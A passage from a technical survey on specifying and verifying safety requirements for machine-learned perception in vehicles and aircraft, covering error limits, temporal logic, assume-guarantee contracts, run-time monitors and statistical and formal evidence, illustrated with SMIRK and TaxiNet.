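| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m: at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process at least 10 images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

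Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but they compare the last row of the table with a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows only 1%. The complete system exceeds the written limit. The network alone meets it but makes too many false detections, so neither meets every limit as written.

The figures are also easy to misread. The 96.1% is a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian. The network found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that had one. A detection counts as false if the area shared by the network's box and the correct box is less than half the area the two boxes cover together. Most of the false detections that remained with the anomaly detector in use were distant children whose boxes missed this threshold. Braking for those children would have been right, so the rate of false detections is not the rate of needless braking.

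An overall rate can hide poor performance on some cases. The network missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, but there were only 1,031 such images, too few to change the overall rate much. An engineer who cares about people stepping in from the side needs a separate limit for them.

The 93% limit came from an example in AMLAS, the assurance method that the project followed, and the team confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it. Borg and colleagues adapted the other limits from earlier work rather than deriving them from an acceptable collision rate. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car always braked at the first opportunity but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. Even a perfect detector could not have prevented one of these collisions, in which the car was travelling at 16 metres per second towards a pedestrian who started 20 metres away and ran towards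 it.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai instead starts from a safety target, using the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Aviation guidance classes the loss of this warning as minor and allows it about once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment allotted missed signs 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, mainly because an average flight is assumed to meet two signs.

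The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$\Pr(\text{fail}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses. With *p* = 0.1, the sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of the 0.0002 target. It reaches the target at *p* ≈ 0.124, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1. The network can miss one image in ten because the system combines 12 images.

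Pai also calculates that developers need 26,393 independent test images to be 99.9% sure that the measured rate is within 0.012 of the true one. The calculation covers only approaches where there is a sign, and Pai leaves false warnings to future work.

### When errors come in runs

Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent, because successive images are alike. The table shows how this dependence can change the result. In every row, the network misses one image in ten overall.

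| Pattern of misses | Approaches that fail | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 0.005% | A quarter |
| Glare on 2% of approaches, where the network misses 90% of images | 2% | 100 times |
| Every image missed on one approach in ten, and none on the rest | 10% | 500 times |

The worst-case failure rate is higher still. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per approach, and each failure takes at least 7 misses, so up to 1.2/7, or about 17%, of approaches could fail. To guarantee the target for every possible pattern of misses, the miss rate would have to be at most 0.0002 × 7/12, or about 0.00012, which is more than 800 times stricter than Pai's limit.

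Pai replies that the independence assumption is only for setting the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. This answer works because one of the requirements is the safety target itself, a limit on the share of whole approaches that fail. Developers who tested only the per-image limit could pass and still miss the target by a factor of several hundred.

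SMIRK's results show how strongly errors can cluster. The network alone missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 0.13%, roughly 70 times higher. Clustering also makes the 208,884 test images less informative than their number suggests, because they came from fewer than 1,900 simulated encounters, with three human figures and two simple shapes.

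### Consistency over time and space

Since successive images are related, an engineer can also require the network's outputs to agree with each other. Suppose the taxiing aircraft moves at no more than 5 metres per second and the camera takes ten images a second. The true distance from the line then changes by at most 0.5 metres between images. If each estimate must be within 1 metre of the truth, two successive estimates *e* can differ by at most 2.5 metres:

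$$|e_{t+1} - e_t| \le 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.$$

A larger jump proves that at least one estimate broke its limit, even if nobody knows the aircraft's true position.

Object detectors need a richer language, because objects enter and leave the picture. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (Dokhanchi and colleagues, 2018) can refer to the objects in each video frame, their classes and the detector's confidence in them, but it cannot describe where objects are in relation to each other. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues added these spatial relations in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, 2022), which can express, for example, that the boxes around a car in successive frames must overlap by a given share of their area.

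One of their requirements is that an object keeps its class once it has one. In slightly simplified notation, the main part is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall a@x.\Big(C(a) > 0 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\forall b.\big((n > x \wedge b = a) \rightarrow C(b) = C(a)\big)\Big).$$

Here *C* is an object's class, with 0 for "not yet classified", and *n* is the number of the current frame. The formula takes each object *a* in every frame and stores the frame number as *x*. If *a* has a class, then in every later frame, any object *b* that is the same object as *a* must have the same class.

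Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this formula on the output of SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects, for six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving videos. The network classed one person as a cyclist in the first two frames, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth, all within 0.12 seconds. The output also broke a requirement that confidence in an object should not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, because confidence in this "cyclist" fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single frame. Six frames are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. On a longer KITTI sequence, the checking program found mismatches in the dataset's labels, which developers treat as correct.

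Changes in the class that a perception system assigns to an object can be dangerous. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian but its perception system did not settle on one class for her, so it could not predict her path.

A detector that called every cyclist a pedestrian would satisfy the class formula, so consistency requirements can only supplement limits on error. The formula also relies on a tracking program to recognise the same object from frame to frame. The researchers assigned identities by hand for the six frames, and some objects were still not tracked correctly. Checking formulas can also be slow, so the researchers identified a restricted part of the logic for which checking time grows only moderately with the length of the recording.

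### Robustness to disturbance

A robustness requirement limits how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. For a network that estimates a number, it can be written as

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta,$$

where *x′* is a disturbed version of the image *x*, and ‖*x′* − *x*‖ measures the difference between them. An invented example for TaxiNet would be that changing every pixel's brightness by up to 1% must not move the estimate by more than 0.1 metres.

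This would not have caught TaxiNet's trouble with shadows, because a shadow changes some pixels by far more than 1%. For natural disturbances, engineers can replace the bound with a list of realistic changes, such as shadows, rain and blur, and require the estimate to stay nearly the same under each. The choice of changes needs some justification. Pai mentions research that uses changes that do not affect how well people recognise the scene, on the principle that a machine should cope with them too.

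A network that gave the same estimate for every image would be perfectly robust but useless, so a robustness requirement needs to be paired with an accuracy requirement. SMIRK's robustness requirements avoid this problem because they specify correct detection regardless of, for example, a pedestrian's size or upright pose. But they contain no numbers, and on a literal reading, failing to detect a single child could violate them.

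Pai questions whether safety engineers need a separate category for robustness. If rain and glare can occur in service, they belong in the operational design domain, and errors in those conditions should count towards the overall error rate. Pai suggests dividing the permitted error into a share for disturbed inputs and a share for the rest. This keeps the link to the safety target but requires estimating how often each disturbance occurs.

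### Abstention when the input is poor

A component can also decline to answer. An engineer then needs two limits, one on how often it accepts an input it should reject, and one on how often it rejects an input it should accept:

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{unsuitable}) \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{suitable}) \le \beta.$$

With only the first limit, a component could pass by rejecting everything.

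SMIRK's anomaly detector compresses the part of the image around the object and then reconstructs it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. In the tests, the detector rejected every cone, cube and other simple shape that the first network had mistaken for a pedestrian, and reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number missed from 210 to 2,972.

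The breakdown of these extra misses is more worrying than their number. All 2,762 were within 50 metres, where the car has least time to brake, and 2,546 involved one figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained three adults in casual or business clothes. The detector probably missed the worker because he was dressed differently, although Borg and colleagues do not investigate this. SMIRK's limits cover all pedestrians together, so checking against them did not reveal the problem with the worker.

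Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it also keeps treating that object as one, so a single mistaken rejection can stop the car from braking for a pedestrian at all. The requirement should specify what happens after a rejection as well as how often rejections may occur. With SMIRK, the driver can still brake, but an aircraft that taxis without a pilot has no such backup.

### Requirements on the training data

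When engineers cannot specify a network's behaviour completely, they can still specify the examples it learns from. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) lists "data as requirements" among the methods for specifying learned components in cars, alongside plain English and formal notations. A simple data requirement sets a minimum number *k* of examples for each condition *c*:

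$$N_c \ge k \quad \text{for every condition } c \text{ in the list}.$$

SMIRK has 20 data requirements, grouped by whether they make the data relevant, complete, balanced or accurate. One requires the images to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Another requires the box marking a pedestrian to be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. A program can check both before training starts. The requirement that the data ensure "AI fairness with respect to gender" includes no figure, so the team had to decide what would satisfy it. They compared their data with Swedish accident statistics and then increased the share of women.

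Whether the requirement to include every type of pedestrian is met depends on which data it covers. Children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's complete data set, but the team trained the network only on adults and kept all the children for the final tests. This made the test harder, but the system still found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres. The network did not need children in its training data in this simple simulated world, but it would be risky to assume the same for real streets, where clothing, movement and backgrounds vary more.

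Meeting the data requirements does not guarantee good performance either. One of Habibullah's interviewees could measure image sharpness objectively, but said its effect on a network's performance was "not at all linear". Borg and colleagues also leave open how to specify examples of things that are not pedestrians. Real streets contain a huge variety of them, from dustbins to statues, but a simulator contains only what somebody has put there. SMIRK's network learned to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders.

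### How practitioners set and maintain the limits

The engineers whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed often work in the opposite direction from Pai. They start with rough requirements, test the vehicle in many scenarios and refine the requirements as they learn how they want it to behave. This can reveal needs that nobody could have listed in advance. But a team that sets its limit after seeing the results may choose one that the network already meets.

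Some requirements are impossible to meet from the start. One interviewee, whose company labels data, said clients had sent precise accuracy requirements with images on which nobody could achieve them. Another described using several algorithms and sensors in parallel so that each could have a less strict requirement. The calculation behind this resembles Pai's and also depends on the errors being independent.

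Limits can also become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people, mostly from the car industry. They conclude that written accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty often lag behind the software as teams retrain networks and replace sensors. New abilities, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, bring expectations about timing and confidence that may never be added to the requirements document. The interviews do not measure how often this happens or whether it has caused accidents, but they suggest that a team should review the limits whenever it replaces the trained network, because the new network could pass every old test while doing a job those tests do not cover.

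## Contracts that derive a component's requirements from the system's

The error limit for the No Entry sign detector came from simple arithmetic, because the detector only warns the pilot and does not affect which images come next. TaxiNet's estimates do affect the next images, because the controller steers by them. Contracts give engineers a way to trace the network's errors through the controller and the aircraft's motion, which they have to do to find out which errors are acceptable.

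### What a contract contains

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair of statements about a component: what it assumes of its surroundings, and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. TaxiNet's position estimator might have this contract, with an invented figure:

> Assume that it is daylight. Guarantee that the estimated cross-track error is within 1 metre of the true one.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) defines contracts in terms of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of one run. If $\mathbb{M}$ is the set of all possible behaviours, a contract is a pair $C = (A, G)$ of subsets of $\mathbb{M}$. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in $A$ also lies in $G$. At night, the estimator above meets its contract whatever it outputs,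 because the assumption is false. The *saturated* form of a contract makes this explicit by adding every behaviour outside $A$ to $G$, which does not change which components meet the contract.

A contract requires more than an interface type does. In the SysML fragment, the estimator's port has the type "real number", so an estimate of +1 metre satisfies the type even if the aircraft is 3 metres to the left. A contract also differs from a test threshold, such as SMIRK's minimum of 93% correct detections, which applies to a measurement on a chosen set of images. A contract covers every behaviour in which its assumption holds, tested or not, and states what the component needs from the rest of the system.

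One contract *refines* another if any component that meets it can safely replace a component that meets the other. In symbols, for saturated contracts,

$$C_2 \preceq C_1 \quad\text{if}\quad A_2 \supseteq A_1 \ \text{ and }\ G_2 \subseteq G_1.$$

The replacement may assume less and must guarantee at least as much. An estimator accurate to half a metre in daylight and at dusk refines the contract above, but one accurate to 10 centimetres, and only at noon, does not, because it assumes more about the lighting.

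*Composition* gives the contract of a system built from two components:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup (\mathbb{M} \setminus G).$$

The system's contract includes the guarantees of both components. It also includes their assumptions, except those that the guarantees already ensure. Suppose the controller's contract assumes estimates within 1 metre of the truth and guarantees that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The estimator guarantees estimates that accurate in daylight, so the system's only remaining assumption is daylight.

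Engineers can do such calculations before any component exists. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) uses the contract calculator from *Pacti* (2023) to relate component specifications to the specifications of a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's cooling system.

The basic rule for proofs with contracts uses the notation $\langle A, M, P \rangle$, which means that any system containing $M$ and satisfying the assumption $A$ also has the property $P$:

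$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P \rangle}$$

If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. Here $M_1 \parallel M_2$ means the two parts running together. For the taxiing aircraft, $M_1$ is the controller with the aircraft's motion, $M_2$ is the camera with the network, and $P$ is the requirement to stay on the taxiway. If the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the estimates it receives satisfy $A$, and the network always produces such estimates, then the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

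### When each part relies on the other

The estimator's contract is unrealistic, because no network can estimate the distance to a line that the camera cannot see. Suppose we add to its assumption that the aircraft is on the taxiway. Both components could then meet their contracts while the aircraft is in the middle of a field with wildly wrong estimates. The estimator would comply because the aircraft has left the taxiway, and the controller would comply because the estimates are wrong.

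Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when a set of contracts avoids this problem, for systems whose requirement is a list of local requirements. Each part's requirement must guarantee what other parts assume about it. The assumptions that a part is physically able to break must also not form a loop.

The components of a feedback system such as TaxiNet depend on each other in a loop by design, but reasoning about their guarantees isn't circular if each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. The aircraft starts on the taxiway, so the first estimate is accurate. The first steering command is therefore right, which keeps the aircraft on the taxiway for the second image.

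### Checking contracts on an AADL model

AGREE, the contract extension for AADL, builds this ordering in time into its proofs. Backes and colleagues describe how it works. An engineer attaches assumptions about inputs and guarantees about outputs to each component in the AADL model. AGREE then tries to prove that every component's assumptions hold, and that the system's guarantee follows from those of its components:

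$$\mathbf{H}(S_a) \wedge \bigwedge_{c} \mathbf{H}(c_g) \rightarrow S_g.$$

Here $S_a$ and $S_g$ are the assumptions and guarantees of the system, $c_g$ is the guarantee of component $c$, and $\mathbf{H}(p)$ means that $p$ has been true at every step so far. To prove an assumption, AGREE may use any guarantee from earlier steps. From the current step, it may use only the guarantees of components that come earlier in a fixed order, so two guarantees cannot justify each other within a step. A model checker, a program that searches a system's reachable states for violations, carries out the proof.

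Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to the NASA flight control system with four computers. One system requirement was that the average of the four signals sent to an actuator stay within bounds, however many computers fail. Each computer's contract limits its signal to the normal maximum if the other three work, to twice the maximum if one other works, and to four times the maximum if none do. A failed computer sends zero. With two computers working, the highest average is therefore (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 times the normal maximum. On a laptop, AGREE proved the system's contract in 7 seconds and each computer's contract in 115 seconds.

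The analysis also found a design that disagreed with its requirement. The requirement was to use a backup value when two redundant sensor signals differed, but in some cases the design averaged the backup with whichever signal agreed with it. The experts decided the design was right and changed the requirement. Backes and colleagues report that this happened often. Changing requirements to match the design weakens the proofs as independent checks on it, although the disagreements did make people decide which version they wanted.

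AGREE assumes that the contracts of the model's lowest-level components are true. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that engineers have to verify those components by other means, and that an error at that level can make AGREE's conclusion wrong.

A contract can therefore describe a part that nobody can verify, such as a person. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) modelled an air taxi with a pilot and a software copilot that reports unreliable position sensors. The pilot's contract was to answer every alert. AGREE proved that the team met its safety requirements if both pilot and copilot kept their contracts. The researchers checked the copilot's program separately and found that it broke its contract by recommending new sensors without checking that they were reliable.

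In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave the copilot the ability to learn which alerts a pilot wants. Their AADL model includes the messages between the copilot and pilot but not the learning. When they let the pilot ignore an alert, the analysis produced a two-step example in which the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available.

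Engineers could treat TaxiNet's network the same way, by writing a contract for it and having AGREE assume the contract holds. They would still need to know what the contract should be.

### Leaving the network out

An early attempt, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), started from the network's inputs. It grouped similar inputs that had the same correct answer and tried to prove that the network gave that answer throughout the region around each group. This worked for 177 regions, though only partly for some, on collision-avoidance networks that each took five input values, whereas a colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million. The paper left open how such regions relate to the safety of the whole vehicle.

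Păsăreanu and colleagues solved the second problem in 2023 by leaving the network and camera out of the analysis. They asked which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, regardless of what produced them.

They modelled the controller and the aircraft as finite state machines, which are lists of states with labelled transitions between them. The coarsest version divides the aircraft's position into three intervals: left (−8 to −2.7 metres), middle (−2.7 to 2.7) and right (2.7 to 8). It also divides the heading into left (−35 to −11.67 degrees), ahead (−11.67 to 11.66) and right (11.66 to 35). The controller chooses one of three commands from the estimated position and heading:

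| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading ahead | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Middle | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The machine for the aircraft gives the result of each command. If the aircraft is in the middle and heading right, for example, going straight takes it into the right interval, and turning left points it ahead. Leaving the taxiway or exceeding 35 degrees leads to an error state.

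With correct estimates, the model checker found no way to reach an error, so the controller was sound. The team then allowed every estimate to be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from the errors. If an aircraft is in the right interval and heading right, going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning right takes it past 35 degrees. Only a left turn is safe, so the algorithm forbids every estimate that would make the controller do anything else. If all estimates from some state led to an error, the algorithm would treat that state as an error too and forbid the estimates that led there.

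The sequences that remain form the *weakest assumption* $A_w$. For any component $N$ that supplies the estimates,

$$M_1 \parallel N \models P \quad\text{if and only if}\quad N \models A_w,$$

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The assumption describes every network that would keep this aircraft safe with this controller, including networks that nobody has trained yet. Any stricter assumption would exclude some safe network, and any looser one would admit an unsafe one.

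### Which wrong estimates are harmless

From the full analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract requirements for single images, which are easier to test than sequences. One of them concerns the aircraft just described, whose true position is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line and whose true heading is 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right. The network's estimate must fall into one of three groups:

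- position −2.7 to 2.7 metres, heading 11.66 to 35 degrees
- position 2.7 to 8 metres, heading −11.67 to 11.66 degrees
- position 2.7 to 8 metres, heading 11.66 to 35 degrees

Only the last group is correct, but the other two are harmless because they also make the controller turn left. If the aircraft is 7 metres to the right of the line and heading 20 degrees right, the network may estimate that it is exactly on the line, an error of 7 metres, as long as its heading estimate is roughly accurate.

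Much smaller errors can violate the requirement. Suppose the aircraft is 2.8 metres to the right and heading 12 degrees right, and the network outputs 2.6 metres and 11 degrees. Each estimate is on the wrong side of a boundary, so the controller goes straight. An ordinary accuracy limit of, say, 1 metre would accept this estimate and reject the one that was off by 7 metres. Boeing is using these derived requirements to help decide what to require of the network.

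The requirements for single images are stricter than the weakest assumption, so a network that always met them would keep the modelled aircraft safe. They could also be used to train the network to produce any harmless estimate, not only the true one. The team left that for future work.

### Using the assumption as a monitor

A run-time monitor could check the network's estimates against the assumption and stop the aircraft at the first forbidden one. But the aircraft's true position is unavailable at run time, which is why the system uses a network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated a second assumption that refers only to estimates. With the coarsest grid, this assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With the finest grid, which has 101 position intervals, it has 301 states compared with 92,709, and generating it took 82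 seconds on a laptop.

A monitor that cannot observe the aircraft's true position generally has to forbid more than one that can. Here it forbids only a little more, because each command in the model has exactly one result, so the starting position and the estimates since then are enough to calculate the aircraft's position. The 7 states of the coarsest monitor match the 7 combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach.

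To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the team ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and recorded how often each true position led to each estimate. They put these frequencies into a probabilistic model checker, which confirmed that the monitored aircraft never reached an error state. It also showed that the probability of violating the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

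This has to happen with any network that sometimes makes a dangerous error. If the probability of a forbidden estimate is at least *q* in every stretch of a given length, the probability of avoiding one for *m* stretches is at most $(1-q)^m$, which approaches zero as *m* grows. Păsăreanu and colleagues list the frequencies for one network. Applying them to the 7 combinations gives a violation probability of about 49% after 10 steps and 97% after 50. A step here can carry the aircraft across a third of the taxiway, so it is longer than the gap between two camera images.

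These figures are the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft, not that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A monitor like this can still be useful if stopping is safe and trips are short compared with the typical time to a violation. At the listed frequencies, it would interrupt about half of all trips within 10 steps, so its main use would be to show that the network needs improvement.

### What the proof leaves open

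The guarantee holds for the finite state machines, but a real aircraft moves differently. The coarse grid is too strict in some places, treating an aircraft 2.8 metres to the right as about to leave the taxiway if it goes straight, although it has more than 5 metres of pavement left. In other places the grid is too lenient. An aircraft 7.9 metres to the right and heading 30 degrees right is safe in the model if it turns left, but a real one would be on the grass before the turn took effect. A gust or a slippery surface would also make the monitor's calculated position drift from the true one.

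Păsăreanu and colleagues reply that the method works with much finer grids, and that earlier work on assumptions for continuous motion should allow them to extend it. Finer position intervals would reduce both errors, but the published versions keep the same three heading intervals. A proof about the real aircraft would need a model that includes every movement the aircraft might make, so that any errors make it too strict.

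Another objection is that the basic rule requires a proof that the network satisfies the assumption, and nobody can provide one. The team agrees that such a proof is infeasible, because it would need a mathematical description of the camera, the weather and everything in view. Instead, the monitor checks each estimate as it arrives, and testers can measure the network against the requirements for single images, although neither method shows in advance that the network will behave well.

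The assumption is also pass-or-fail, so a network that breaks it once in a million steps fails just like one that breaks it constantly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* notes this limitation and instead calculates a probability of failure, using separate error frequencies for bright and dark images. TaxiNet put the heading in the right class for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and pointing along it, the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 31%, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

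In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the network outputs a set of possible positions instead of a single estimate. The set is large enough to include the true position with a chosen probability, and a filter allows only commands that are safe for every position in it. This reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state, compared with a filter that used a single estimate. If the set is large, however, there may be no command that is safe for every position, and the aircraft gets stuck.

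This method's guarantee also weakens over long runs. Even with perfect perception and no stuck states, the proven upper bound on the probability of an unsafe state is $1-(1-\lambda)^{n}$ after *n* steps, where $\lambda$ is the risk that the filter accepts for each command. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound reaches 63% after 100 steps. The true probability may be much lower, but the proof does not show this.

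### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption comes from the controller and the aircraft alone, so it contains no information about whether a particular network is good enough, or in what light. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from a given network and its measured errors. Their *perception contract* assigns to each true state *x* a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

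- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's actual estimate lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the system stays safe even if the estimator outputs anything in $M(x)$.

A larger set is easier for the network to conform to but harder for the controller to handle. For the same system and conditions, the network's estimates lie within the perception contract, which lies within what the weakest assumption allows. Engineers can reuse the weakest assumption when they retrain the network, but they have to check the perception contract against new data.

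Li and colleagues build the contract from samples. They fit one function to the network's typical estimate in each state and another to the size of its errors. They then calculate every state the aircraft could reach if the estimates were anywhere within the fitted error range. If some of these states are unsafe, their algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the environments with the worst errors, and tries again.

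They tested this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the runway and 120 metres up. The environment had two variables, the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of lighting conditions in which the calculated states all stayed within the safe approach path. The set excluded most very dim and very bright conditions, as well as some with normal brightness because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. It included some fairly dim conditions because the sun made up for the lack of other light.

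All 30 simulated landings within the accepted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions broke the safety requirement. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm predicted that a combination of positions and lighting would be unsafe, and all 30 simulations under those conditions failed. In a similar study of a drone flying through gates, all 20 flights in the accepted fog and light were safe and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

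The method thus separates good conditions from bad ones well, but it does not prove that the landings are safe, because the proof requires every estimate to lie within the contract. The team aimed for 90% of estimates to do so in the landing study and 70% in the drone study, and measured 92.4% and 72.4%. One of the 30 safe landings left the calculated region, and 30 simulated landings are too few to rule out occasional failures. Li and colleagues also point out that the measured figures apply only if conditions in service occur as often as they did in the samples.

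Other researchers use error bounds to design the controller itself. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports that its controllers kept a small simulated racing car safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method. The method's safety guarantee also depends on the error bound being valid.

### Correcting perception during operation

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but during operation the system knows the estimate and not the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn the contract around. For an estimate *y*, they take the set of all true states that could have produced it,

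$$M^{-1}(y) = \{\, x : y \in M(x) \,\},$$

and give the controller the most dangerous state in that set. Suppose a car's network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, and the contract shows that the true gap could be anything from 14 to 23 metres. The controller then acts as if the gap were 14 metres. If the true state is always in the set, and a command that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others, the car stays safe.

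The team tested this in a driving simulator in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering programs. With perfect information, the car completed all of them safely. With its neural networks, it was safe only in the 9 scenarios with clear skies, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect information, so the correction did not work simply by making the car crawl or stop.

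Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states that lay outside the calculated set. They had trained another neural network to produce the sets, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction prevented failure in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering program, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. The steering program may affect how often the car reaches states where the sets are wrong, so a conformance figure measured with one program may not hold for another.

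## Evidence that a requirement is met, and how it is combined

The example contract for TaxiNet's network guarantees that every estimate made in daylight is within 1 metre of the true value. Engineers use five main kinds of evidence to show that the network meets this contract, or at least how often it does.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on sampled situations | A lower bound on the success probability, at a chosen confidence | Samples that resemble the situations in service |
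| Formal proof about a component | The component meets its contract in every case | An accurate mathematical description of the component |
| Bounds on a network's output | The output stays within limits for every input in a stated range | A range that includes the inputs that matter |
| A supplier's specification | Nothing by itself, because the argument simply takes it as true | The supplier's own evidence |
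| Run-time monitoring | Whether the requirement has held so far on this run | Correct data about the quantities in the requirement |

### What a run of passes establishes

Suppose a simulated aircraft completes 1,000 independent, randomly chosen taxiing runs without leaving the taxiway. Its true success probability may still be below 100%. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives the lowest success probability that is still plausible after such a result. For *k* passes in *n* trials and a confidence *c*, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

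$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i} = 1-c.$$

The left side is the probability of at least *k* passes. If every trial passes, it reduces to $p^n$, so the bound is $(1-c)^{1/n}$. For 1,000 passes and 99.9% confidence, this is $0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.9931$. An aircraft with a success probability below 99.31% would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing every run. One failure in the 1,000 trials lowers the bound to about 99.1%.

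The 99.9% describes the method. If many teams tested many systems this way, at least 99.9% of their bounds would be correct.

Very low failure rates need a huge number of trials. To show at the same confidence that an aircraft fails at most once in a million runs, engineers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 6.9 \text{ million}$$

runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 9.2 million in all.

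The calculation is valid only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance. A team that keeps testing until the figures look good will tend to report a bound that is too high. The trials must also be independent, so successive images from one approach to a sign do not count as separate trials.

Someone must also decide which situations to sample. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with random elements. A Scenic program for the taxiing aircraft could randomly select a time of day, a type of cloud and a starting position, each with stated probabilities. Each run of the program produces one concrete scene, which a simulator plays out. The resulting bound applies to the distribution of scenes that the program defines. If the program rarely generates rain, an aircraft that always fails in rain can still score well.

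### Bounds on a network's output

A neural network verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in a range by sending ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Consider a network whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates that the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, although the true maximum is 1 because the two units are never positive together. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, one unit is always 0 in each half, so it can prove that the output is at most 1.

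Practical tools tighten bounds and split ranges in this way on a large scale. They stop when they have proved the property, found an input that breaks it, or run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 such tools. The organisers set them 3,618 problems on 553 networks, including these:

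| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Input values | Average time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Generated camera images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| Large colour images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

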